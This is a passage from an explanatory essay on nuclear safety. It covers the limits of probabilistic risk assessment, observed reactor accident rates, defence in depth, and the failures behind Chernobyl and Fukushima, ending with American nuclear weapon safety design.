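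The study did not cover trained operators turning off a working safety system because an instrument had misled them. The human errors it included were mostly omissions, such as forgetting a valve or acting too late. These are much easier to list than the things people might do for good reasons in a situation they have misunderstood. The pressurised-water reactor the study used as its example also came from a different manufacturer than the one at Three Mile Island. The steam generators at Three Mile Island held less water, so a loss of feedwater affected the reactor faster.

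Rasmussen's team had included hydrogen burning among the ways a containment might fail after a meltdown. But they treated a core as either safe or fully melted, so they did not consider one that half melted and then cooled, with a bubble of hydrogen above it. The summary also claimed that the containment "would ultimately fail" if the core melted. The containment at Three Mile Island held, so the study was too pessimistic on this point.

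Some engineers already knew that operators could make this mistake. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut the injection when the pressuriser level rose. The reactor was at low power, and they found the leak after about 20 minutes. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer of both reactors, warned in a memo early in 1978 that the same response at full power could uncover the core. His company had not passed the warning to the operators at Three Mile Island by the time of the accident, so the danger was still an unknown unknown to them.

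Monitoring, the guard that should have stopped the accident early, made it worse. The containment held with a good deal of strength to spare.

### Calculated and observed accident rates

Forty years later there was enough operating experience to test the 1975 figure, at least roughly. Siu (2021), in *I Still Have Nightmares About That Class*, puts the worldwide total at about 18,700 reactor-years and lists three major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The observed rate is

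3 / 18,700 ≈ 1 in 6,200 reactor-years

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives 5 / 18,700, or about 1 in 3,700. Counting Fukushima as one accident and adding the partial meltdowns at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 gives six accidents, or about 1 in 3,100.

At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the expected number of accidents is 18,700 / 20,000 ≈ 0.94. The observed number was three, about three times as many, but if the true average were 0.94, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance of three or more. The 95 per cent range for the underlying rate runs from about 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 2,100. This range includes the 1975 figure, and the observed rate is within the study's own margin of a factor of five.

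The comparison is also slightly unfair to Rasmussen's team, because they studied American water-cooled reactors, not Chernobyl's design. Siu gives about 4,360 reactor-years for the United States alone up to 2019. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in that time was about 20 per cent. The record therefore suggests that the estimate was too low but does not prove it.

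For present-day reactors, Siu charts the chance of an accident among about 440 reactors for three average core damage frequencies. The arithmetic gives:

| Average frequency per reactor-year | Average time between accidents | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 years | 89% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 45 years | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 227 years | 20% |

No such accident has happened in the 15 years since Fukushima, but even at the highest of these frequencies, the chance of going 15 years without one is about one half. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the average is no worse than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year would take about 300,000 reactor-years without such an accident, or nearly 700 years at the present number of reactors.

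In their 2021 article *Empires Built on Sand*, the sociologist John Downer and the physicist M. V. Ramana used this kind of difficulty to criticise reactor safety assessments broadly. They argue that regulators cannot know that severe accidents are as rare as calculated. Nobody can test a reactor for long enough to check, so regulators have to rely on judgements about whether the models are complete and resemble real plants. The extreme reliability of airliners can be checked because thousands of very similar aircraft fly millions of hours, which reveals their faults. There are far fewer reactors, and their designs vary.

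Defenders of reactors reply that old accidents are weak evidence about new plants, because designs differ and owners fix what went wrong. Siu makes the statistical part of this argument: changes in design and operation make past data less relevant, and there is even less data for any one plant. The reply is fair. American control rooms, training and emergency procedures changed a great deal after 1979, so the historical average probably overstates the risk of a repeat.

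But it also makes the newer, lower estimates harder to check. If a design change makes earlier experience irrelevant, a new reactor starts with almost no record, and its low estimated accident frequency comes entirely from calculation. Downer and Ramana make a strong case about what experience can confirm, but it does not follow that the calculated figures are wrong, or that a PRA cannot show which of two designs is safer.

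### Dealing with what a PRA omits

If accidents happen more often than calculated, the list could be incomplete or the numbers assigned to the listed events could be wrong. Lewis and his colleagues accepted that no event tree could be mathematically complete, but they wrote that it was important to show with reasonable assurance that the omissions were small.

The NRC's 2017 guidance, written by Drouin and colleagues, explains how to do this for omissions that analysts know about. If a plant's PRA leaves out earthquakes and the owner wants to use it to justify a change, the owner can add earthquakes to the model or try to *screen* them out, by showing that they cannot affect the decision or that their contribution to risk is negligible. The screening calculation may use the worst credible outcome, a less extreme but still pessimistic one, or a realistic estimate, and NRC staff check whether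 the choice suits the purpose. If the owner cannot justify the omission, the staff will probably not accept the application as risk-informed.

This works only for items that somebody has suggested. In 2012 the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, asked specialists to name the uncertainties in PRAs for fires, earthquakes, shutdown periods and the course of an accident after core damage. *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012) records 133 uncertainties and describes 78 in detail. Only six of the 78 concern completeness. That may mean few important things were missing, but specialists also cannot name omissions they have not noticed.

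Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose estimating the unlisted part from experience with similar machines. They add an event called "unknown causes" to the fault tree. If *P*ₖ is the probability of failure from listed causes and *P*ₜ the probability from all causes, then, assuming the two kinds of cause are independent, the unlisted causes have probability

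*P*ᵤ = (*P*ₜ − *P*ₖ) / (1 − *P*ₖ)

For example, if a PRA finds a 10 per cent chance of failure but similar systems fail 30 per cent of the time, *P*ᵤ is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22 per cent. Everett and Dezfuli, who work on spaceflight, note that even the best launch vehicles have failed about once in 200 launches. An engineer who calculates one failure in 10,000 for a new rocket should suspect that something is missing from the calculation. Early risk assessments of the Space Shuttle identified only a small fraction of the risk that later emerged.

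In the full method, all these quantities are ranges, and engineers revise their belief about the total risk after seeing the PRA. They must also judge what fraction of the risk such an analysis usually finds, which averages 30 per cent in one worked example. The method lets successful operation count as evidence against large unlisted dangers, which an ordinary PRA hardly allows.

For reactors, the worldwide record gives a total of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and the 1975 study gives 0.5 × 10⁻⁴. By the same arithmetic, if unlisted causes explained the whole difference, they would account for 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or about two-thirds of the risk. But the record is also compatible with no difference, and Three Mile Island began with failures the study had listed. The difference therefore includes wrong numbers and misjudged human behaviour as well as missing causes. Its source matters a great deal for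 deciding what to fix, but hardly at all for deciding whether a plant is safe enough, since the public is exposed to the total risk.

Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, argue that unlisted failures cannot enter the calculation at all. They describe engineering knowledge as a collection of information that grows over time. At any moment, analysts can calculate the probability of an event only if their current information defines it. That information does not yet include undiscovered ways for a safety system to fail, or when they will appear. They write that only a clairvoyant could know that no such failures remained.

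Their example comes from the South Texas plant, where an electrical fault shut down one of the reactors in December 1995. Three of the 57 control rods stopped a few inches short of the bottom, though the rods had passed their drop test when the core was new. Investigators found that irradiated fuel assemblies of a new design were becoming prone to buckling, which nobody had known to be a problem in reactors of that type. The safety margin in the rods still kept the reactor shut down.

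The two positions differ on what a probability is. Siu writes that PRA analysts usually treat it as a degree of belief, though not everyone accepts this view. Under it, an engineer can reasonably assign a 20 per cent probability to the failure of "something not on the list" without saying what that is. Wortman and Kee want a probability to refer to an event that the available information defines. They are right that no analysis of the plant itself can produce the 20 per cent. That figure has to come from the record of other machines, and its value depends on how similar they are to the plant. Engineers can learn from many rocket launches, but they may have almost no record to draw on for a new kind of reactor.

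Omitting causes of accidents from a risk calculation lowers the total, but pessimistic assumptions elsewhere raise it, which is why Lewis's group could not say whether the 1975 study's total was too high or too low. Wortman and Kee therefore go too far when they claim that such calculations always make protection look better than it is.

### Two views of defence in depth

If analysis cannot settle how much has been left out, regulators need another basis for deciding how many layers of protection to require. In May 1999 the NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, set out two in *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*. It consists of a letter to the agency's chairman and a paper by four people at the committee.

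On the *structuralist* view, layers of protection are a principle in their own right. Designers repeatedly ask what would happen if a barrier failed, and add another. A plant must have a containment building and an emergency plan, no matter how unlikely analysts think it is to need them. The paper describes American regulation up to that time as structuralist.

In the *rationalist* view, layers of protection compensate for specific weaknesses in the analysis. Regulators first set numerical goals, such as a maximum core damage frequency. Analysts then calculate whether the plant meets them and how uncertain that result is, and designers add protection where the uncertainty is too large. According to the letter, a rationalist might conceivably approve a reactor with no containment if the calculated frequency of large releases were low enough.

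Incompleteness can support either view. A structuralist keeps the containment because the list of accidents may be wrong in ways nobody can identify. A rationalist also wants protection against omissions, but wants a reason for where to put it. In the committee's example, fire risk assessments of the time left out the damage that smoke could do to equipment, so a rationalist would require barriers against smoke. This approach works well for a known omission but gives no guidance on unknown ones.

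The committee wrote because it thought regulators were sometimes using defence in depth as an excuse. It cited delays to new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes and to requirements for digital control systems. It also had evidence that engineers taking the structuralist approach, who examined plants one barrier at a time, had missed some significant accident sequences. These were found only when analysts used PRA to examine the plant as a whole.

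In the letter, the committee proposed limiting the uncertainty of each result as well as the result itself. A plant that met its goal for large releases but with too much uncertainty would need a better containment or a lower calculated risk. Because a PRA cannot quantify all the uncertainty, the committee suggested making the limit on the calculable part strict enough to cover the rest, but it gave no way to determine how strict that limit should be. The attached paper acknowledges that neither view has a reliable test for when there is enough defence in depth.

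As a practical compromise, the four writers proposed keeping the structuralist view for the main lines of defence, such as preventing core damage and containing it, and using the rationalist view for the details beneath them. They expected the rationalist view to provide the stronger foundation eventually, once PRA could handle most of the important phenomena. The compromise fits Three Mile Island well, because the plant had a containment even though no 1979 analysis would have justified one on the grounds that operators would switch off the emergency cooling.

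After Fukushima, an NRC task force recommended keeping defence in depth as the main organising principle and adding explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis. Nourbakhsh, in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, suggests deciding case by case, relying on calculation where both the uncertainty and the possible harm are small and on traditional layers of protection where they are large. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to judge how uncertain the analysis is, and that judgement will not reflect unknown unknowns.

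### The licensing reforms of 2025–26

American policy has since moved further towards calculation. Congress asked for more risk-informed regulation in a 2019 law, which Wortman and Kee note with some concern. The NRC's definition of "risk-informed", however, combines risk estimates with margins and defence in depth. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency, in Executive Order 14300, to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The NRC continued the work specified in the order when a lapse in federal funding later halted its normal operations.

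The large pipe break section of the NRC's July 2026 proposal is rationalist in the committee's sense, because it relies on the low estimated frequency of such breaks. It would let an owner make changes that raise the core damage frequency by no more than about one in a million per reactor per year. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, so an increase of that size at every one would add, on average, less than one accident every 10,000 years. The NRC could not tell from operating records whether an owner had kept to the limit, so it would have to judge compliance from the PRA.

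In 1999 the advisory committee worried that excessive caution would hold back the use of risk assessment, but in July 2026 it warned of the dangers of relaxing the rules. By then, the 2025 order had told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires.

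## Chernobyl, Fukushima and hazards someone had already found

The operators at Three Mile Island repeated a mistake from a similar plant because nobody had passed on the warning. The accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 did far more damage, and in both cases somebody had found the hazard years before. Soviet physicists had discovered, partly through measurements on the reactor that later exploded, that the shutdown rods of the Chernobyl design could briefly add reactivity. Engineers working for the owner of Fukushima Daiichi had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level.

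### Steam and graphite

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK, in which the fuel sat in vertical tubes through which water flowed and boiled. In an American power reactor, the cooling water also slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite does most of the slowing and the water mainly absorbs neutrons. When steam replaces water, more neutrons survive and reactivity rises. This raises the power, which produces more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and this feedback a *positive void coefficient*.

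The effect of losing water depended on what else was in the core. A new core contained extra absorbers, which the operators removed as the fuel aged to get more energy from the uranium. *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), a report by the international advisory group INSAG, measures the effect in units of β, the share of fission neutrons that emerge late. Losing all the water would have changed reactivity by −2β with fresh fuel, but by +4β to +5β in a core that had run for a long time. Above +1β, a chain reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and its power can multiply many times in a second.

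The designers had calculated that losing water would have a much milder effect, adding at most 2β of reactivity at first and then shutting the reactor down as the last of the water went. Experiments from 1973 onwards at the Leningrad plant, the first of the series, showed the void coefficient climbing to about +5β as the absorbers came out. But nobody had measured or calculated it below half power, according to a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted.

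The control rods added a second problem. Most had a length of graphite, the *displacer*, hanging below the absorber. When the operators withdrew the absorber, the displacer kept water out of the channel, which made the rod more effective. The displacer was shorter than the 7-metre core, and with the rod fully withdrawn, it sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water below it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rose at the bottom of the core while the absorber was only beginning to enter the top. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out the lower water, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

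The net effect of a shutdown depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. Operators counted these as the *operating reactivity margin*, expressed as an equivalent number of rods. Calculations made after the accident gave these results:

| Margin | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| about 30 rods | strong reduction in reactivity |
| about 15 rods | reduction of less than β in the first six seconds |
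| 7 rods | increase throughout the first eight seconds |

The operating rules required crews to shut the reactor down at once if the margin fell to 15. A crew that noticed only when the margin was far below 15 would therefore have been following the rules by pressing the shutdown button, even though doing so could destroy the reactor.

### Warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975, fuel failed in Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant and radioactive material escaped. The historians Sheretyuk and Karpukhina call this the largest accident of the period before Chernobyl, and a precursor to it. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. A commission set up by the ministry responsible for the design evidently suspected other causes too, because in May 1976 it asked for urgent work on how steam affected reactivity. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific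 manager, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but nobody installed one until after 1986. The staff at Chernobyl never learned what had really happened at Leningrad.

Physicists found the rod effect in November and December 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might add reactivity, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting the number of rods that operators could fully withdraw.

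In February 1984 the chief designer's organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 and require the others to be at least half a metre into the core. The limit never reached the operating procedures, and the new rods did not arrive. Shteynberg's commission calculated that a crew could have obeyed the limit with a margin of only three to five rods, so it might not have been enough even if the plants had adopted it.

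By 1984, the rod effect was a known unknown to the reactor's designers. They knew it existed but had not calculated how bad it could be in an old core at low power. The IAEA reports a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise, but without that calculation this view was a guess.

The way the industry was organised made it easier to leave the guess alone. Until 1984 nuclear safety was supervised by a division of the ministry that was also responsible for the reactor's design. The designers had also avoided abrupt shutdowns where they could, because the electricity grid depended on these plants. Much of the protection therefore consisted of written instructions, which did not mention the hazard. Representatives of the scientific manager later traced the reliance on instructions to years of accident-free operation of military reactors, which had persuaded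 people that correct instructions were enough.

### The night of the test

The Chernobyl test on 26 April 1986 was meant to improve safety. According to Nuclear Engineering International, engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after the plant lost its electricity supply could power the cooling pumps for a while. They should have settled this before Unit 4 entered service in December 1983. A trial on Unit 3 in 1982 had failed because the turbine did not supply enough current for long enough, and the plant had tried again in 1984 and 1985.

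Operators began reducing power early on 25 April. At 2 p.m. the grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait, and they ran the reactor at about half power until 11:10 that night. By then xenon, the poison that had stopped B Reactor, was reducing reactivity.

| Time on 26 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:05 | Power is 720 megawatts of heat, close to the 700 planned for the test |
| 00:28 | During a switch between control systems, power falls from about 500 megawatts to 30 |
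| 01:03 | Power has settled at 200 megawatts; operators start a seventh coolant pump |
| 01:07 | Operators start an eighth pump |
| 01:22:30 | A computer stores the state of the core, from which analysts later calculate a margin of 8 rods |
| 01:23:04 | Valves cut off steam to the turbine and the test begins |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms register a rapid rise in power, which passes 530 megawatts |
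| 01:23:49 | An alarm indicates a burst fuel channel |
| 01:24 | The crew feels severe shocks; the rods stop before reaching the bottom |

The operators had withdrawn most of the rods to raise the power against the xenon. They probably did not know how low the margin had fallen. The computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure, and there was no alarm. They also thought of the margin as a reserve for keeping the power evenly spread, because nobody had told them that the shutdown system depended on it. Most of the instruments inside the core were useless at low power, and controlling such a reactor could take up to a thousand adjustments an hour.

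The reactor's power did not rise during the first 36 seconds of the test, and Shteynberg's commission found nothing in the records that required intervention. The commission could not establish why the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, but he may have been ending the test.

Xenon in the middle of the core had left the upper and lower halves running almost as separate reactors. The water entering at the bottom was within about 3 °C of boiling, so a small rise in power there could produce a lot of steam. The rods caused that rise. In one set of calculations, the total power reached 31 times its starting level after six and a half seconds. When the analysts varied the initial distribution of power by up to 20 per cent, it could reach 64 times the starting level.

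The structure around the core also had a cliff edge. Its relief pipes could handle steam from two burst channels, but steam from more than two would lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate. All the channels were welded to this plate, so lifting it would break the rest. As the plate moved, it also jammed the control rods about halfway down. Unit 4 had no containment building like the one at Three Mile Island, though nobody has shown that such a building would have held.

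The institute that had designed the reactor disputed that the rods started the surge, though it had an obvious interest in the answer. In 1990 it calculated that their effect was too small and suggested other contributors, such as pumps drawing in steam. Shteynberg's commission replied that nobody had published evidence for these alternatives in four years, and that the records showed the pumps delivering water steadily. An earlier Kurchatov study had compared 13 proposed causes with the recorded data and found that only the rods fitted.

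INSAG thought it hardly mattered which explanation was right, because the fault existed and could have caused the accident. That view is reasonable for Chernobyl because Soviet engineers could correct every suspected weakness at once, but it would not have been reasonable for Castle Bravo. The engineers replaced the control rods, reduced the void coefficient with fixed absorbers and richer fuel, and added 24 fast rods that entered the core in about 2.5 seconds.

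### How the blame moved

The first international account was the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986). It relied mainly on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that August. They attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff, and did not disclose the fault in the control rods. Yet V. P. Volkov, who led a Kurchatov group on the safety of these reactors, had written to his director on 1 May, five days after the explosion, blaming the rods and the void coefficient.

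Several foreign analysts could not reproduce the published power surge from steam alone, so they looked for an additional cause and identified the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987. By 1992, when INSAG revised its account in INSAG-7, much of the case against the operators had been dropped.

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though it should have |
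| They broke the rules by disconnecting the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked a turbine signal that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power; the signal might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They let the reactivity margin fall too low | Confirmed, but the margin mattered for reasons the operators did not know |

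INSAG still called some of the crew's actions "most ill judged", above all the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one planned. This criticism is fair, because the crew did not need to know about the displacers to stop a test that had already gone wrong.

Shteynberg's commission put more weight on the design. It pointed out that an RBMK could reach a similar state without any staff error. If an automatic signal cut the power from full to 200 or 300 megawatts while the margin was 26 rods, which the rules allowed, xenon could take the margin below 15 within about an hour. Shutting down at that point might have had the same result. If so, better discipline would have made the accident less likely but would not have removed the danger.

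Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, thought even the revised account was unfair. In Nuclear Engineering International he attacked the claim that a high flow of coolant had brought boiling down to the bottom of the core. He was not neutral, since he had gone to prison for his part in the accident, but Shteynberg's commission also thought that the extra pumps had, if anything, hindered the surge.

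### The tsunami estimates for Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built Fukushima Daiichi on Japan's Pacific coast, on a cliff that it cut down to 10 metres above the local reference sea level for Units 1 to 4. TEPCO raised its estimate of the highest tsunami twice.

| Year | Design tsunami | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 metres | The 1960 tsunami from Chile, as recorded at a nearby port |
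| 2002 | 5.7 metres | A new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers |
| 2009 | 6.1 metres | Newer data on the seabed and tides |

The 2002 method relied on historical records of large earthquakes, which showed few off Fukushima. But in July 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters judged that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, of a kind that produces unusually large tsunamis, could happen anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan. It estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that one would happen somewhere along that stretch within 30 years.

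In 2008 engineers at a TEPCO subsidiary applied this assumption by taking a model of the earthquake behind the 1896 tsunami, which had struck further north, and moving it to the sea off Fukushima. The calculated water level reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. That July Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the matter, and the company kept its existing design height in the meantime. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami hit the plant.

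TEPCO was not alone in treating floods as a minor subject. Floods had already caused trouble at Blayais in France in 1999 and at Madras in India in 2004. Anyone in the industry could have read about Blayais, whereas Chernobyl's staff had not been told about Leningrad. Yet risk analysts generally discounted external floods before Fukushima, according to *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016). The paper, by NRC staff, also mentions an "urge to dismiss lessons" from plants of other designs or in other countries.

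### The wave and the switchgear

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0 and released about 16 times the energy of the earthquake assumed in 2008. It cut the plant's outside power lines, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. The largest wave arrived about 50 minutes later. The water around Units 1 to 4 reached a height of about 11.5 to 15.5 metres and was up to about 5.5 metres deep on the ground.

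Most of the diesels and much of the switchgear, the panels that route electricity to pumps and valves, stood in basements, so the flood disabled them together in a common-cause failure. TEPCO did have some diversity, since two of the generators for these units were cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a separate building. Those generators survived, but the water flooded the switchgear they needed. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries, and with them most of their instruments. Debris carried by the tsunami damaged the seawater pumps that removed the plant's heat. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted over the next few days.

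Units 5 and 6 stood 3 metres higher than Units 1 to 4. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 and its switchgear kept working, and the operators used its power to cool both reactors.

At Onagawa, about 120 kilometres to the north and closer to the epicentre, another company had built its plant at a height of 14.8 metres, although it first estimated a tsunami of only about 3 metres. The ground sank by about a metre in the earthquake and the wave reached about 13 metres, so the plant stayed above it by less than a metre. The generous site height saved the plant, as the extra fuel tubes had saved Hanford's production, but it did not keep all the water out. Siu and colleagues describe how seawater surged past a barrier without overtopping the site and caused significant flooding inside, after the earthquake had cut several of the power lines.

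### What the courts made of the 2008 estimate

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the estimate made the disaster foreseeable. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of professional negligence. Prosecutors argued that they should have stopped the reactors until protection was in place, but the judges did not think the evidence of a giant tsunami was reliable enough to require that. An appeal court agreed in 2023. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two defendants still alive, including Muto.

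In July 2022 the same district court ruled for shareholders in a civil case and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen. The court considered the government's 2002 assessment scientifically credible and found that watertight doors and similar work could probably have prevented the worst of the accident. The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling on 6 June 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty to be liable.

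Residents also sued the state for failing to make TEPCO act. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled against them, three to one, without deciding whether the tsunami was foreseeable. The majority reasoned that the regulator would have ordered a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate. The real earthquake was much larger, and its waves came over the eastern side of the site as well as from the south-east, so the wall would probably not have kept them out.

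TEPCO's defenders regard the 15.7-metre estimate as a trial calculation. It assumed an earthquake like a past one, but in a place where nobody had recorded one like it, and specialists disagreed about whether that was justified. TEPCO sent the question to a learned society, which was a normal way to handle such a disagreement. The estimate also matched the real flood partly by luck, because the real earthquake broke a far longer stretch of the fault than anyone at TEPCO had assumed.

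The company's critics reply that its managers did not need to believe the 15.7-metre estimate to act on it. A wave that high would have covered ground where a single flood could disable every source of power, and the company's existing estimate had nearly doubled since the plant was built. In the critics' view, it was reasonable to study the new estimate further, but the managers should have protected the switchgear and batteries while they waited for the result. In 2012, an inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made.

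The critics have the better argument about engineering, whatever the law required. The judges in the criminal case were considering whether the evidence justified closing a power station, but much weaker evidence would justify fitting watertight doors or putting a spare generator on higher ground. The argument about the sea wall also supports the critics, in a way, because a wall depends on predicting the wave's height and direction correctly, whereas a sealed switchgear room would have helped against a wave from any side, provided the seals held.

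### Cliff-edge tests

After the Fukushima accident, regulators in Europe and Japan ordered stress tests. Operators had to assume increasingly severe floods and earthquakes, regardless of how likely they were, and report the point at which the plant would suddenly lose an essential function. European operators also had to assume the plant had lost all power and all normal cooling, whatever the cause, and work out how many hours remained before the fuel was damaged.

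This approach avoids the argument that delayed TEPCO. An owner can discover that a 15-metre wave would flood all the switchgear, and that moving a few panels would remove the weakness, without first settling whether such a wave is credible. But somebody still has to decide which cliff edges are unlikely enough to leave alone, and that requires an estimate of likelihood.

Siu and colleagues think the image of a cliff edge can also mislead, because it draws attention to floods that rise above a wall, although lower ones can be dangerous if a seal has failed. When American plants inspected their flood protection after Fukushima, they found leaking or missing seals and unexamined paths for water, some of them well below the height of the design flood. Floods can also wear away a bank or seep through it. If analysts assume that any flood above a certain height melts the core, their calculations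 will favour a higher wall over better warnings, watertight rooms or quicker repairs.

### Portable pumps and generators

The other response was to provide equipment that was not designed for one particular accident. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of all normal AC power and of their usual means of removing heat, whatever the cause. The industry's plan, called FLEX, has three stages. Operators first use installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators kept on the site, and finally bring in more from two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, meant to deliver within 24 hours. France created a national team with similar equipment.

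Portable equipment protects against some unknown unknowns because it can supply water to a reactor whatever stopped the pumps. But it only helps in accidents that develop over hours, such as a loss of decay heat removal. It could not have helped at Chernobyl, where the first sign of a burst channel came nine seconds after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button.

The events of March 2011 are the best evidence on whether it would work, and they are mixed. At Fukushima Daini, a sister plant about 12 kilometres south of Daiichi, one outside power line survived. Workers laid some 9 kilometres of temporary cable by hand and brought in replacement motors, and all four reactors cooled down safely. At Daiichi, vehicles carrying generators began to arrive about six hours after the blackout, but Siu and colleagues report that the first connection, at Unit 2, did not supply power until the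 next afternoon. Minutes later, a hydrogen explosion in the Unit 1 building damaged the cables and equipment. Fire engines pumped water towards the reactors, but TEPCO later concluded that some of it had leaked away through other pipes.

Much of that delay came from improvisation. American plants now have pre-installed connection points, written procedures and regular drills, so they should be considerably faster. But no American plant has yet had to use the full scheme to prevent core damage, and drills do not reproduce debris, aftershocks, radiation or a crew worried about their families. Siu and colleagues list the reliability of temporary equipment among the subjects where risk analysts still lack adequate data.

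Critics object mainly to the standard of protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had led the questioning at the emergency cooling hearings, complained that much of the equipment was commercial machinery not built to the standard of a plant's safety systems. In January 2019, the NRC turned its order into a permanent rule. Its staff had proposed requiring owners to protect the equipment against the latest estimates of floods and earthquakes at each site, some of which exceeded the original design basis. The commissioners voted three to two to drop that requirement and deal with such plants case by case.

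The vote allowed an owner, in principle, to store the emergency pumps where a newly recognised flood could reach them. The pumps would then be vulnerable to flooding, like the diesels at Fukushima, even though the hazard had already been calculated. The majority could argue that owners had already done much of the work and that the NRC could still order more.

### Knowledge that nobody used

At both Chernobyl and Fukushima, someone had already identified the hazard before the accident, but no one was required to act on it. Each plant needed someone with the authority to impose a temporary precaution while experts continued to study the hazard, and a deadline for making the precaution permanent or letting it lapse.

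Hindsight makes it easy to overstate this. Engineers receive many warnings, most of which come to nothing, and a company cannot rebuild its plant after every alarming calculation. TEPCO had a disputed estimate and faced real uncertainty about what to build. The designers of the RBMK had much less excuse, because the effect had been measured and they had a list of remedies.

Some of those remedies were cheap. According to the IAEA, Soviet officials announced changes for the remaining reactors less than a month and a half after the explosion. One was to reset the switches that stopped the rods at the top of their travel, so that most rods would stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core.

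## Nuclear weapons certified without test explosions

American weapon designers have had to guard against accidents that nobody has described, unlike those at Chernobyl and Fukushima, where somebody had already identified the hazard. They chose parts whose behaviour depends very little on how an accident unfolds. Since the last US test explosion in 1992, they have also had to judge whether ageing weapons still work by using simulation, component tests and the records of old explosions, so an effect they have overlooked is much harder to catch.

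### Crashes, fires and charred circuits

In the 1960s American bombers routinely flew with nuclear weapons on board, and some of them crashed. A B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of the bombs from exploding. In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs went off on impact, scattering plutonium. A crash near Thule, Greenland, scattered more plutonium in January 1968, and the Air Force stopped its airborne alert flights that year.

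None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, the physicist Kidder told Congress that the 45-year record was perfect in this respect. But the record is weak evidence of safety because it covers few accidents. The Defense Department lists 32 serious ones between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance that none of them caused one. Some of the weapons were also incomplete at the time, which weakens the evidence further.

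Sandia set up a nuclear safety department in 1968 under William Stevens, who later wrote its history, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). He began by reviewing the military's accident reports. His engineers also exposed components to fire and found that a circuit board, normally an insulator, could conduct electricity once charred, connecting wires that its designers had kept apart. They could not have found this connection by studying a circuit diagram, because no diagram shows it.

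### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

If a fire can rewire a circuit, engineers cannot list every path that stray electricity might take. By 1972 Sandia had developed a safety system that did not need such a list. A panel of physicists outlined it in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

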